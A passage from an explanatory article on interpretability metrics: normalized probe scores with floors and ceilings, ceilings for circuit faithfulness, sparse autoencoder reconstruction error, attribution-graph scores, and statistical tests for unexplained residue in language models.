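The headroom is the gap between floor and ceiling, in which a probe can show its worth. The normalized score is the share of the headroom that the probe recovers:

normalized score = (probe's score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

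Garg's ceiling depends on how well the input determines the target. No probe can exceed it, because the network computes its internal signals from the input and cannot add information about the target. A noise ceiling instead depends on how much a response varies between repeats.

A probe can score below the floor, as Garg found for a network trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello. An earlier probe had classified each square as black, white or empty with 74% accuracy. The floor was 80%, the accuracy of a predictor that labeled each disc with its original color, ignoring the rule that captured discs change color. The probe's accuracy was therefore no evidence that the network tracked captures. Another probe, which classified discs as belonging to the current player or the opponent, reached 99%, far above its floor of 81%.

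Garg also trained small transformers to combine the results of 32 studies into one estimate of an effect. For each study, the network received the reported effect and its sampling variance, a measure of imprecision. The true effect also varied between studies, but the network did not receive the size of this hidden variation. The best weight for each study is 1 / (sampling variance + hidden variation), so the network had to infer the hidden variation from the scatter of the reported effects.

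The probe's target was the logarithm of the studies' total weight. The floor used only the sampling variances, and the ceiling also used the reported effects. Garg had generated the data, so could calculate both exactly. The largest network was then tested on new data in which sampling variance made up most of the uncertainty.

| | Original data | New data |
|---|---|---|
| Probe's raw score | 0.64 | 0.40 |
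| Floor | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Ceiling | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| Headroom | 0.81 | 0.37 |
| Share of headroom recovered | 78% | 82% |

The raw score fell by more than a third because the new data contained less information about the target. The headroom shrank by more than half, and the probe still recovered about the same share of it. But the network did get worse at estimating the effect relative to an ideal method that knows the hidden variation. Its error had been within 3% of the ideal method's, and it rose to more than twice that method's error.

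The headroom between floor and ceiling can vanish in two ways. The floor rises to the ceiling when the target hardly depends on the hidden variable. If the sampling variances are enormous, for instance, the hidden variation barely affects the weights, so the sampling variances alone predict the total. The ceiling drops to the floor when the input contains little information about the hidden variable, as when imprecise measurements mask the real differences between studies. Both happened in the new data, but the falling ceiling accounted for most of the lost headroom. In simulated gene measurements, where Garg could vary the two causes separately, the headroom was large only when the target depended strongly on the hidden variable and that variable was clear from the data.

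With real data, researchers usually have to estimate the ceiling by training the best predictor they can on the full input. If that predictor is imperfect, the estimated ceiling is too low, and the probe seems to recover a larger share of the headroom than it does. If Garg had estimated the original ceiling at 0.70 instead of 0.82, the recovered share would have been 91% instead of 78%.

In Fudenberg and colleagues' lottery data, a lookup table based on a tenth of the responses had an average error of 69.47, worse than prospect theory's 67.38. With that table as the ceiling, prospect theory would appear 106% complete. Garg could not estimate the ceilings for most published probes of language models and set them to 1, which can only lower the normalized score.

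### From probes to circuits

A circuit's ceiling depends on the number and kind of parts it may contain. The circuit doesn't lack information in the way a probe can, because it receives the whole prompt and the network's output depends only on the prompt. Wu and colleagues state the usual convention that the best possible faithfulness is 1, because the whole network reaches it. But a circuit limited to 24 connections may be unable to reach 1, since it can't include the whole network.

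No one appears to have published a ceiling for the faithfulness of circuits of a given size. The approach below adapts Garg's method to estimate one, but it is not an established procedure.

Researchers would fix everything that affects the score before seeing any results, as Garg recommends for probes. That means the prompts, the metric, the ablation method, and the number and kind of parts. A convenient metric is answer agreement, which is how often the circuit gives the same answer as the full network, including when the network is wrong.

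They would then score a trivial predictor, such as one that always gives the most common answer, and random circuits of the same size. The higher of the two scores is the floor. Random circuits alone may set too low a standard. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compared each of 75 circuits with 100 random sets of connections of the same size, and every circuit ranked above all 100.

A random set of connections may not link the input to the output, so *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* builds its random circuits from complete paths. The published indirect-object circuit was more faithful than at least 90% of these random circuits, even when they contained 90% of the network's connections. In *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024), an indirect-object circuit with only 0.4% of the network's nodes beat at least 80% of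 random circuits containing up to about 60% of the network.

Beating random circuits is less impressive than it sounds, because even a random circuit with most of the network's connections will probably lack one that the task needs. On a task with two possible answers, a circuit also has to beat a coin flip, which would agree with the network about half the time.

On harder tasks, random circuits can be difficult to outperform. *Query Circuits* tested a standard search method, EAP-IG, on multiple-choice astronomy questions in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. The circuits EAP-IG found needed about 100,000 connections, or 25.9% of the total, before they outperformed random ones.

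A floor would also help interpret puzzling results from Méloux and colleagues. Besides the 10-connection circuit for completing a range of years, other searches found circuits with 17 and 23 connections. All three had the same 20% error rate and the same KL divergence to two digits. Circuits this small may be unable to exceed 80% agreement. Or the connections may contribute nothing, in which case random circuits would score just as well.

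For the ceiling, researchers would use the score of the best circuit they can find at the same size, preferably after trying several search methods. They should choose this circuit on one set of prompts and score it on another, because the circuit that scores highest on any one set does so partly by luck.

Researchers should also choose the circuit by the metric they intend to report. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of equally large circuits found by the same search method on four language tasks. The circuit with the lower KL divergence gave worse answers in 13–24% of pairs, depending on the search method.

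Sampling a model's answers also limits a circuit's score. Researchers would estimate this limit by running each prompt repeatedly, finding the share of runs that give the most common answer, and averaging that share over all the prompts.

Suppose a circuit agrees with the network on 85% of prompts, the floor is 60%, and the best circuit found at that size reaches 90%. The normalized score is

(0.85 − 0.60) / (0.90 − 0.60) = 83%

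With a ceiling of 1, the circuit would recover 0.25 / 0.40, or 62.5%, of the headroom. The residue would be 37.5%, compared with 17% under the lower ceiling, even though the circuit gives the wrong answer on the same 15% of prompts in either case.

### How precise is the normalized score?

A normalized score needs an uncertainty interval, because dividing by the headroom magnifies chance errors. With the example's headroom of 0.30, an error of 1 percentage point in the circuit's agreement changes the normalized score by more than 3 points. With 100 test prompts, the 95% interval for the agreement is about 78% to 92%. Even if the floor and ceiling were known exactly, the interval for the normalized score would be 60% to 107%. With 1,000 prompts, the normalized score's interval narrows to 76–91%.

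The floor and ceiling are estimates, as is the circuit's score, so researchers should recalculate all three each time they resample the prompts. Rai and colleagues drew 2,000 pairs of resamples from each test set to measure the uncertainty in ordinary faithfulness scores. Resampling the test prompts doesn't capture the variation in the circuit search.

Geng and colleagues report enough data for a rough calculation. In one of their tasks, a small four-layer network completes the documentation of a Python function. The published circuit for this task has 24 connections and gave the same answer as the network only 34.00% of the time. Geng and colleagues also made circuits by replacing three quarters of the published connections with others. These averaged 10.87%, which can serve as a floor. The most successful search method produced 30 circuits with 24 connections each, which averaged 37.19%.

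| Ceiling | Calculation | Share of headroom recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Average circuit from the best search | (34.00 − 10.87) / (37.19 − 10.87) | 88% |
| Perfect agreement | (34.00 − 10.87) / (100 − 10.87) | 26% |

The published circuit is nearly as good as anything the searches found at that size, but it fails to reproduce two thirds of the network's answers. The floor matters little here, since lowering it to zero would raise the first figure only to 91%. The ceiling matters far more, and 37.19% is too low because it is the average for the 30 circuits, and the best of them must have scored at least that much.

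### Why the ceiling is probably too low

The best circuit found gives only a lower bound on the ceiling, since a better one may exist undiscovered. Fudenberg and colleagues make the same point about studies that use a machine learning algorithm as the benchmark for a theory, because the algorithm may itself fall short of the best possible predictions by an unknown amount. In the earlier example, finding a circuit with 95% agreement would reduce the tested circuit's normalized score from 83% to 71%, even though the tested circuit had not changed.

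Trying every circuit is impossible except in tiny networks. Even with just ten connections, GPT-2 small allows more than 10³⁸ different circuits.

*Query Circuits* provides a clear example of a search that made the ceiling look too low. The poor results on astronomy questions could have meant that these questions require a large share of the network, or that EAP-IG had missed the right connections. The researchers tried a better search, which also looks for circuits on paraphrases of a question and keeps the one that works best on the original wording. On questions from the same exam collection, circuits with 1.3% of the connections recovered about 60% of the network's performance on average. The researchers conclude that the earlier search method caused the poor results. However, keeping the best of several attempts also makes a high score by chance more likely, so a fair floor would be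 the best score from the same number of random circuits.

Some methods offer a limited guarantee. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes an algorithm that starts with the whole network and removes components one at a time, as long as what remains meets a required level of faithfulness. It stops when no single remaining component can be removed. Trying the components in a different order might lead to a smaller circuit. Removing two components together might also work when removing either one alone does not, because some components counteract others. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, the faithfulness of the indirect-object circuit rose and fell as the researchers removed more of its connections.

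Researchers can at least report a range for the normalized score. The true ceiling lies between the true score of the best circuit found and the noise ceiling, which is 1 for reproducible output. In the worked example, the normalized score therefore lies between 62.5% and 83%, apart from sampling error. A further search narrows this range only if it finds a better circuit, which raises the lower bound on the ceiling.

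Even an exact ceiling would measure only how well a circuit reproduces the network's output. Geng and colleagues tested ten small networks whose designers had built in known mechanisms. The true circuits agreed with the networks on 97–100% of answers. In nine of the ten networks, circuits of the same size found by EAP-IG did slightly better on average. The correct explanation would therefore have scored below the ceiling, and a circuit that reached the ceiling could have contained the wrong connections.

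## What sparse autoencoders leave unexplained

Attention heads, connections and neurons are awkward units for an explanation because each may take part in many unrelated behaviors. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) links this problem in neurons to superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many of them. Researchers train sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to find more meaningful units. These units reproduce the network's internal signals only approximately, so part of the behavior may be missing from the explanation before anyone has chosen a circuit.

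### Features, errors and variance

An SAE takes the network's signal at one layer and one token position, a vector x that usually contains a few thousand numbers. It rewrites this vector as

x = b + f₁ × d₁ + f₂ × d₂ + … + error

Here b is a constant vector, each d is a direction the SAE learned in training, and each f is the strength of the corresponding feature on this token. A dictionary may hold a million features, but typically only a few dozen are active (have a strength above zero) on any one token. Researchers work out what a feature represents by looking at the texts on which it is active.

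The error is the difference between the signal and the SAE's reconstruction. The usual summary is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU):

FVU = average squared length of (x − reconstruction) / average squared length of (x − average x)

The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is the share of the variation in one internal signal that an SAE fails to reconstruct. It does not measure how much of the network's behavior is unexplained. An SAE that reconstructs the signal perfectly has an FVU of 0, and one that always returns the average signal has an FVU of 1. If the signal's squared distances from its average add up to 100 and the squared reconstruction errors add up to 20, the FVU is 0.20.

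### How one direction can hide the error

FVU gives the most weight to whatever varies most. Delisle and Tan (2026) found in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* that 70–99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of ten language models lay along a single direction. This happens because early layers write a few enormous values on certain tokens, and these values attract attention from other positions. An SAE can bring its FVU close to zero by reproducing this direction almost perfectly.

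If w is the direction's share of the variance and "content" means everything outside it, then

total FVU ≈ (1 − w) × content FVU

In Qwen-2.5-7B, the content made up only about 0.11% of the variance. The SAEs missed 33.0% of that share, which is less than 0.04% of the total variance, so they still explained 99.96% of it.

Delisle and Tan removed the dominant direction before training and added it back to the reconstruction afterward. This reduced the content error by 33.9% in Qwen-2.5-7B, but by only 0.8–4.9% in the other models. In most of the models, then, the SAEs were missing much of the content for other reasons, and the dominant direction had mainly made this harder to see.

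The size of the distortion depends on how researchers prepare the signals. Content FVU was typically 2–5% higher than total FVU in two public collections, Gemma Scope and Llama Scope. It was about twice total FVU in Gemma Scope 2 and about 99 times total FVU in Qwen Scope. The Qwen Scope gap nearly vanished when Delisle and Tan excluded the roughly 0.8% of tokens with extreme values, which Qwen Scope's developers had also excluded from training.

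### What the error contains

An SAE's error may consist of features the SAE has not learned, or of structure that no sum of a few features can express. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) tried to separate the two in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*. They examined 329 SAEs from Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, trained on Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They ran the models on 300 passages of 1,024 tokens and dropped the first 200 or so tokens of each, which are easier to reconstruct. This left about 247,000 signals.

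The researchers then tried to predict the error from the original signal x with a linear map, which makes each number in the prediction a weighted sum of the numbers in x. They fitted the map on 150,000 signals and tested it on the other 97,000. If the SAE lacks a feature, that feature's direction stays in the error, and a weighted sum of the numbers in x can often recover the feature's strength.

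The map predicted about half of the error vector, according to the paper's summary, although the share of variance it predicted ranged from 15% to 72% across SAEs. A similar weighted sum predicted the size of the error (its squared length) much better, at over 90% according to the summary, with a full range of 70–95%. But size is only one number per token, so predicting it does not reveal what the SAE missed.

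The Gemma reconstructions were about 10% shorter than the original signals, but the map seems to have done more than correct for this shrinkage. If it had done only that, the predicted error would have pointed in almost the same direction as x. The cosine similarity between them, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, was only about 0.5.

The map predicts the error but doesn't explain it, because it uses every number in the signal at once and doesn't identify individual features. The researchers can still use the map to divide the FVU into a linear part, which the map predicts, and a nonlinear part, which remains after they add the predicted error to the SAE's reconstruction.

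Suppose a small SAE has an FVU of 0.30 and the map predicts half of its error, which leaves a nonlinear part of 0.15. A larger SAE has an FVU of 0.24, but the map predicts 37.5% of its error, so the nonlinear part is still 0.15. The improvement came entirely from the linear part, which fell from 0.15 to 0.09.

Engels and colleagues found this pattern in two middle layers, layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. The nonlinear part stayed roughly constant as the dictionary grew if the number of active features per token stayed the same, but it shrank when more features could be active. In four other layers, it shrank somewhat as the dictionary grew, though few SAEs were available for comparison.

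Several tests suggested a real difference between the linear and nonlinear parts of an SAE's error. If a part is a sum of nearly perpendicular features, its squared length should be easy to predict from the signal. The squared length of the nonlinear part was noticeably harder to predict than that of the linear part. The researchers also trained a new SAE on each part of one SAE's error, where the two parts were about equal in size. The SAE trained on the linear part left 54% of the variance unexplained, compared with 59% for the one trained on the nonlinear part. Features learned from the linear part also scored about 5 percentage points higher on interpretability, measured by whether a language model could predict from a feature's description when it would be active.

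These differences are modest, and both new SAEs missed more than half of what they were trained on. The results support the paper's claim that the nonlinear part contains fewer unlearned features, but they don't show that it contains none.

The nonlinear part also affects the network's performance. When the researchers added either part back to the reconstruction and ran the rest of the network, the loss improved roughly in proportion to the size of that part.

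Attempts to reduce the nonlinear part had mixed results. A better way to choose which features activate lowered the total fraction of variance unexplained by 3–5% but hardly changed the nonlinear part. SAE reconstructions from earlier components of the network predicted 4–14% of the nonlinear part, so some of what looks nonlinear at one layer has a simpler description elsewhere.

### Does the error level off?

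Researchers often describe how the error falls with dictionary size n by fitting the curve

FVU = A × n^(−α) + B

The first term shrinks toward zero as the dictionary grows, and B is the error that would remain with an unlimited dictionary. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) reports that adding such a constant substantially improved the fit. The researchers were unsure whether there should be one and suggested unstructured noise in the signals as a possible cause. When Engels and colleagues fitted the curve to layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, B was higher than the nonlinear part of the error. If that extrapolation holds, even a very large dictionary would leave some linearly predictable error.

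But a good fit does not show that the error stops falling. In an invented example, where r is the size of the dictionary relative to the smallest one, the curve 0.19 + 0.11 × r^(−0.25) levels off at 0.19, while the curve 0.30 × r^(−0.065) keeps falling toward zero.

| Relative size | FVU, constant of 0.19 | FVU, no constant |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| 4 | 0.268 | 0.274 |
| 16 | 0.245 | 0.251 |
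| 64 | 0.229 | 0.229 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.193 | 0.122 |

The two curves differ by less than 0.01 up to a relative size of 64, but one eventually levels off at 0.19 while the other falls to zero. The widest range of SAE sizes in Gemma Scope is also a factor of 64, from about 16,000 features to about a million. Small differences in how well each SAE was trained could determine which curve fits better.

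Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Wall*, offer a reason why the error might level off. They fitted scaling curves to 844 Gemma Scope SAEs covering all 68 layers of two Gemma 2 models, but only six layers had enough dictionary sizes to estimate a constant. Within each model, the constant was higher in layers where the signals formed a more curved, higher-dimensional surface. A sum of a few features can cover only a flat patch, so it can only approximate a curved surface, as straight segments approximate a circle.

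Zaher and colleagues trained SAEs on 150 artificial surfaces to separate the effect of curvature from those of a layer's other properties. The SAEs reconstructed perfectly flat surfaces almost without error. On most of the others, curvature was the best predictor of the error that remained with the largest dictionary, which had 4,096 features. This supports the geometric explanation, but more features might keep reducing the error, just as shorter segments follow a circle more closely. The researchers say the error falls only slowly over the dictionary sizes they can train, and they leave open whether it would persist in an unlimited dictionary.

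Even a proven limit would hold only for a particular kind of explanation. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that stores two features in one number, one as a positive value and the other as a negative value. If the two are rarely active together, any purely linear decoder leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained. A decoder that also sets negative values to zero recovers the first feature almost exactly, and it recovers the second after a change of sign.

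### Dictionaries for a single subject

An SAE's error also depends on the range of text its dictionary has to cover. A general dictionary uses much of its limited space for common patterns. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025) cites an example from Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. The model could list every London borough, but a dictionary of 34 million features contained features for only about 60% of them.

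O'Neill and colleagues trained SAEs on layer 20 of two Gemma 2 models using only medical text, about 195,000 questions and answers. These SAEs explained 15–20% more of the variance than comparable Gemma Scope SAEs, and less of their remaining error was linearly predictable. Many of the medical SAEs' features represented medical concepts such as infectious mononucleosis, while several of the general features active on medical text represented words such as "often" and "used".

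This improvement did not require a larger dictionary, so much of the general SAEs' error on medical text must have come from incomplete learning. The medical SAEs give a narrower explanation, though, because they were designed only for medical text. Their features also scored higher on automated interpretability tests, but even SAEs that have learned little may score well on such tests. Shi and colleagues cite an experiment in which SAEs whose directions had barely changed from their random starting values scored close to fully trained SAEs on several common evaluations.

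### From missing variance to missing behavior

To find out how much an SAE's error affects behavior, researchers replace the network's original signal with the SAE's reconstruction and measure the loss. An early practice was to report the damage as the compute needed to train a smaller model with the same loss. O'Neill and colleagues repeat the best-known figure, from *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. With a 16-million-feature SAE inserted, GPT-4's loss matched that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

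Loss falls slowly as compute grows, so a small increase in loss corresponds to a large reduction in compute. If loss were proportional to compute^(−0.05), for example, a model with a tenth of the compute would have a loss only 12% higher. A 90% reduction in equivalent compute therefore does not mean that the SAE failed to explain 90% of GPT-4. The compute measure is still useful for judging whether the damage matters in practice, since a score such as "98% of loss recovered" can make a serious drop in ability look negligible.

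Explaining more of the variance in a layer's output does not always bring the model's output closer to the original. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) tests two simplified versions of the MLP layers in Gemma 3 4B. One keeps only the most active neurons and passes their combined output through a trained linear map. The other uses transcoders, dictionaries that predict an MLP layer's output from its input. The neuron version left much more variance unexplained, but it kept the model's output probabilities closer to the original's, as measured by KL divergence. The paper reports the same pattern in other models and concludes that some of the structure transcoders capture is irrelevant to the model's behavior.

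### Replacement models and error nodes

An SAE describes a signal but does not explain how the network computed it. To explain the computation, Ameisen and colleagues built a replacement model, a more interpretable copy of the network in which a cross-layer transcoder replaces the MLP layers. Each transcoder feature reads the signal at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output at that layer and every later one. They left the attention layers unchanged.

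"Circuit Tracing: Revealing Computational Graphs in Language Models" tested its largest replacement model for a small 18-layer network, which had 10 million features, on prompts that the original network had completed correctly but with less than 80% confidence. The replacement model chose the same next token as the original half the time. Small errors had accumulated from layer to layer.

To study a single prompt, they then corrected these errors. They ran the original network on the prompt, recorded the difference between each MLP output and the features' reconstruction of it, and added that difference back as an error node at each layer and token position. They also fixed the attention patterns at their original values. The corrected model's logits match the original's exactly.

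That match is guaranteed because the error node supplies whatever the features miss. Suppose one number in an MLP layer's output is 10 and the features supply 7 of it. The error node then supplies 3. If the features supplied nothing, the error node would supply 10 and the total would still be correct. An exact match is therefore no evidence that the features are good. In the first case, the explanation accounts for only 7 out of 10, and the other 3 is copied from the original network. Another prompt would need new error values.

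The researchers draw the result as an attribution graph, the same kind of graph that Zhao and colleagues used to detect faulty reasoning steps. Its nodes are the prompt tokens, active features, error nodes and possible output tokens. An error node has outgoing connections but no incoming ones, so the graph does not show where the node's value came from.

In one case, Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a misspelled, erratically capitalized request for malware. The researchers could not trace what had activated the features associated with refusal, because nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, which represent activity the features don't capture.

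### Scoring the graph

Ameisen and colleagues score a graph by how much of the influence in it comes from error nodes. They take the absolute size of every direct effect and rescale the effects so that each node's inputs add up to 1. The influence of a path is the product of the values along it. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, spell out the two resulting scores:

replacement score = share of the influence on the output token that starts from the prompt, not from error nodes

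completeness score = average share of a node's inputs that do not come from error nodes, weighted by the node's influence on the output

Suppose an output token gets 80% of its input from one feature and 20% from an error node. The feature gets 75% of its input from the prompt and 25% from another error node. Only 0.80 × 0.75, or 60%, of the influence leads all the way back to the prompt, so the replacement score is 0.60. For completeness, the output token has a weight of 1 and the feature a weight of 0.80:

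(1 × 0.80 + 0.80 × 0.75) / (1 + 0.80) = 0.78

Completeness is higher because it gives credit for each well-explained step, even on a path that begins at an error node.

Both scores measure shares of influence, not shares of the output. If one error node raises a logit by 2 and another lowers it by 2, both count as unexplained influence even though their effects cancel. The scores also leave out how attention patterns form, because the graph takes those patterns as given. For the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku shows that the earlier "Sally" leads to the prediction "Sally", but not that the model attended to that word because it had followed "Aunt".

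### How newer architectures raise the scores

For the 18-layer network, Ameisen and colleagues report a replacement score of 0.61 and a completeness score of 0.80 with the cross-layer transcoder. With a separate transcoder for each layer and the same total number of features, the scores were 0.37 and 0.78.

Shorter paths probably account for most of the difference in the replacement score. The reported average path length is 2.3 steps for the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 for the separate transcoders. If the completeness score is roughly the share of influence that remains after each step, the replacement scores should be about 0.80^2.3 = 0.60 and 0.78^3.7 = 0.40, close to the reported values. The cross-layer transcoder left almost as much unexplained at each step but needed fewer steps. Whether it computes its answers in the same way as the original network is a separate question.

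Zhuo and colleagues improved the scores further by letting the number of active features vary by layer. Middle layers are harder to reconstruct than early or late ones, but a common design activates the same number of features in every layer. Their method activates the 360 strongest features per token across all 36 layers of Qwen3-8B-Base, so harder layers can get more. They compared it with three alternatives on the same 100 prompts.

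| Method | Active features per token | FVU | Replacement | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared across layers | 360 | 27.1% | 0.617 | 0.902 |
| Equal number in every layer | 360 | 27.6% | 0.577 | 0.894 |
| Shared across layers and tokens | 289 | 29.0% | 0.578 | 0.889 |
| Learned threshold for each feature | 452 | 32.2% | 0.589 | 0.897 |

Compared with using an equal number of features in every layer, the new method reduced the influence of error nodes from 42.3% to 38.3%, a small gain. The table also shows that methods can rank differently on variance and influence. The method with learned thresholds had the worst FVU but the second-best graph scores, probably because its additional active features gave influence more paths that avoid error nodes.

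### Three figures that measure different things

Three figures measure different things, but people sometimes quote each as the share of a language model that remains unexplained. The first is a fitted constant of about 0.19. The second is the 39% of influence that comes from error nodes when the replacement score is 0.61. The third is about three quarters, inferred from a companion paper to *Circuit Tracing* in which the Anthropic team judged that its graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts it tried.

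| Figure | What it is a share of | How researchers obtained it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.19 | Variance in an internal signal | Extrapolation to an unlimited dictionary at a fixed sparsity |
| 39% | Absolute influence on the output token | Measurement with a finite dictionary in an 18-layer network |
| About three quarters | Prompts | Researchers' judgment of graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku |

No formula converts one of these figures into another, because a small error in one direction can affect the output more than a large error in another. The influence from error nodes also builds up over many layers, while the fitted constant describes a single signal.

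How much insight a graph gives depends on more than its scores. The "Sally" graph could have a perfect replacement score and still be uninformative, because the interesting step happened in the attention pattern. Conversely, Ameisen and colleagues found interesting mechanisms in graphs with many error nodes. They also had to prune the graphs to make them readable. In one example, cutting a graph from 236 nodes to 55 lowered its completeness from 0.87 to 0.70, because the discarded nodes then counted as errors.

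The unexplained share depends on the measure, even for a single dictionary. The 10-million-feature transcoder for the 18-layer network had a reconstruction error of about 11.5%, but error nodes accounted for 20% of the weighted inputs and 39% of the influence. Without error nodes, it produced a different next token from the original network on half of the test prompts. With them, its output matched the original network's on every prompt.

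## Telling an unfinished explanation from an irreducible remainder

Listing all of a network's weights eliminates the unexplained remainder as completely as adding error nodes does. Anyone who runs GPT-2 small with its roughly 124 million weights can reproduce all of its outputs, including its mistakes, without learning anything about how the model works. A remainder can therefore be irreducible only for explanations of a stated size and vocabulary.

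Suppose a network has memorized 1,000 unrelated phone numbers. An explanation limited to 100 entries can cover at most 10% of them, so the other 90% are an irreducible remainder at that size. If the limit rises to 1,000 entries, the irreducible remainder falls to zero.

Sometimes enlarging an explanation doesn't help because it can't use the kind of term it needs. Suppose a network outputs 1 when exactly one of two features is active and 0 otherwise, and each feature is active half the time, independently of the other. No weighted sum of the two features explains any of the variance in the output, because neither feature on its own correlates with it. An explanation that can also multiply features leaves nothing unexplained, because the output equals x + y − 2xy, where x and y are the features, with values of 0 or 1.

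A limit on an explanation's size should cover the computation it requires as well as its length. A researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that looks for mathematical explanations of neural networks, gives the example of AlphaZero. This game-playing network learned without any training data. In principle, a short program containing the rules of the games and the training method, plus a random seed, is enough to reproduce its weights. This explanation is tiny and leaves nothing unexplained, but using it means training AlphaZero again.

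### Tests on a residue

Once researchers have decided what kind of explanation to allow, they can start by rerunning the network on the same inputs. Any unexplained behavior that changes between runs is random variation, which no explanation based on the input can remove. Unexplained behavior that recurs has a cause inside the network, but that cause may be either a mechanism or interference with no pattern. The test is misleading if an unrecorded condition, such as server load, changes between runs.

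Researchers can also train a simple predictor to guess the residue from the input or from internal signals, as Engels and colleagues did for the errors of sparse autoencoders. If the predictor succeeds on new inputs, the residue contains a pattern that the explanation lacks. Failure is weaker evidence, because the residue may follow rules that the predictor cannot learn. For example, a cryptographic hash function's input fully determines its output, yet no practical predictor can guess the output better than chance. Success can also mislead, because the residue of a deterministic network is always some function of the input, and a large enough predictor could learn that function by recomputing the network. The predictor should therefore be no more complex than a mechanism the researchers would be willing to add to the explanation.

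A third approach is to enlarge the explanation and plot how much behavior remains unexplained. A steady decline means the explanation was incomplete, while a curve that levels off suggests a limit for that vocabulary. As with dictionary sizes for sparse autoencoders, the available range may be too short to tell the two apart. A flat stretch can also end suddenly, since adding either of two attention heads alone may change nothing if the mechanism needs both. A decline can be uninformative too, because any explanation leaves less unexplained as it approaches the whole network, so researchers should check that their additions help more than random ones of the same size.

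When the residue is part of an internal signal, researchers can delete it and see whether the output changes. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, studied small transformers trained to output the largest of four numbers. Their explanation leaves out a small effect of the numbers' positions on attention. Setting this effect to zero moved the average accuracy from 99.92% to 99.93%, so an explanation of the accuracy doesn't have to include it. If accuracy had dropped, the explanation would have been missing something relevant. An unchanged output is less conclusive when backup components can compensate for the deletion, or when the measure is as coarse as accuracy.

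Unexplained behavior spread evenly over all inputs suggests small errors everywhere, while a cluster on one recognizable group of inputs suggests a mechanism that operates only there. In the transformers that output the largest number, the explanation's copying step is accurate except when all four numbers are below about 7. These sequences are roughly 0.01% of the total, so a random sample of 1,000 would probably contain none. Even if 1,000 random tests find no mismatches, the true mismatch rate could still be as high as 0.3%.

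A low average mismatch can hide large failures on some inputs, so researchers need to search for the inputs where the explanation and the model differ most. If they find no large mismatch, that is evidence against such failures only to the extent that the search was thorough. An adversarial search can also turn up bizarre inputs that the explanation was never meant to cover. Researchers who compare enough groups of inputs will find one with a large unexplained remainder by chance, so they should check any such group on new inputs.

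Finally, researchers can change the ablation method. A residue that vanishes under another method is probably an artifact. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* reports that in GPT-2 small, ablating only the indirect-object circuit with signals from corrupted prompts did more damage than ablating the entire network. The same happened with a circuit that completes a range of years with a later year. The effect disappeared under zero ablation. But a new method can hide a real gap, for instance if its replacement values supply what the omitted parts contributed. Residue that persists under several methods is more likely to be real, although the methods may share a flaw, such as creating combinations of signals that never occurred in training.

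### Statistical tests of published circuits

The same 2024 paper turned some of these ideas into formal statistical tests. Such a test begins with a null hypothesis, a claim that researchers keep unless the data would be very unlikely if it were true. The three strictest tests have these null hypotheses:

- **Equivalence:** on a random prompt, the circuit does better at the task than the network between 40% and 60% of the time.
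- **Independence:** once the circuit is gone, the remaining network's score on a prompt is statistically independent of the full network's score.
- **Minimality:** for every connection in the circuit, removing it changes the score more than removing a randomly added connection would, at least 90% of the time.

All three describe an ideal circuit, so a circuit passes if the data do not contradict the null hypothesis.

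| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two circuits compiled from known programs | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Continuing a repeated sequence (induction) | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Completing a Python function's documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect object | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Later year | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The induction and documentation circuits come from toy transformers, while the two that failed every test come from GPT-2 small.

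Of the three tests, independence is the most useful for detecting an unfinished explanation. If scores from the rest of the network still tend to vary with how well the full network does, that part of the network retains some information about the task. The indirect-object circuit failed this test, which fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that restoring omitted heads brought back many of the network's errors. It also failed minimality. The researchers could remove about 20% of its connections, and about 50% of the later-year circuit's, without making either circuit less faithful. A circuit can therefore be incomplete even when it contains unnecessary parts.

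The equivalence test is harder to interpret because it counts how often the circuit does better than the network, not by how much. A circuit whose logit difference was always 0.001 below the network's would fail, while one that was 3 too high on half the prompts and 3 too low on the other half would pass. Passing is also weak evidence when there are few prompts, and the paper did not measure how often the equivalence and independence tests miss real differences.

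More lenient tests compare each circuit with random ones. Ablating any of the four circuits found in trained networks did more damage than ablating random circuits of the same size drawn from connections outside that circuit. When the random circuits could include any of the network's connections, ablating the documentation circuit no longer did distinctly more damage. The paper concludes that the published circuits fall short of the ideal but are far from random.

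### Proving how accurate a network is

Tests on a sample of inputs can miss rare failures. Gross and colleagues instead proved lower limits on accuracy that cover every input. Their transformers have one layer with one attention head and no MLP layer. The input is four numbers from 0 to 63, so there are about 16.8 million possible sequences. The head attends more to larger numbers, with attention multiplied by about 3.4 for each increase of 1, and copies what it attends to. The researchers found this mechanism in one network and confirmed it in all 151 of their training runs.

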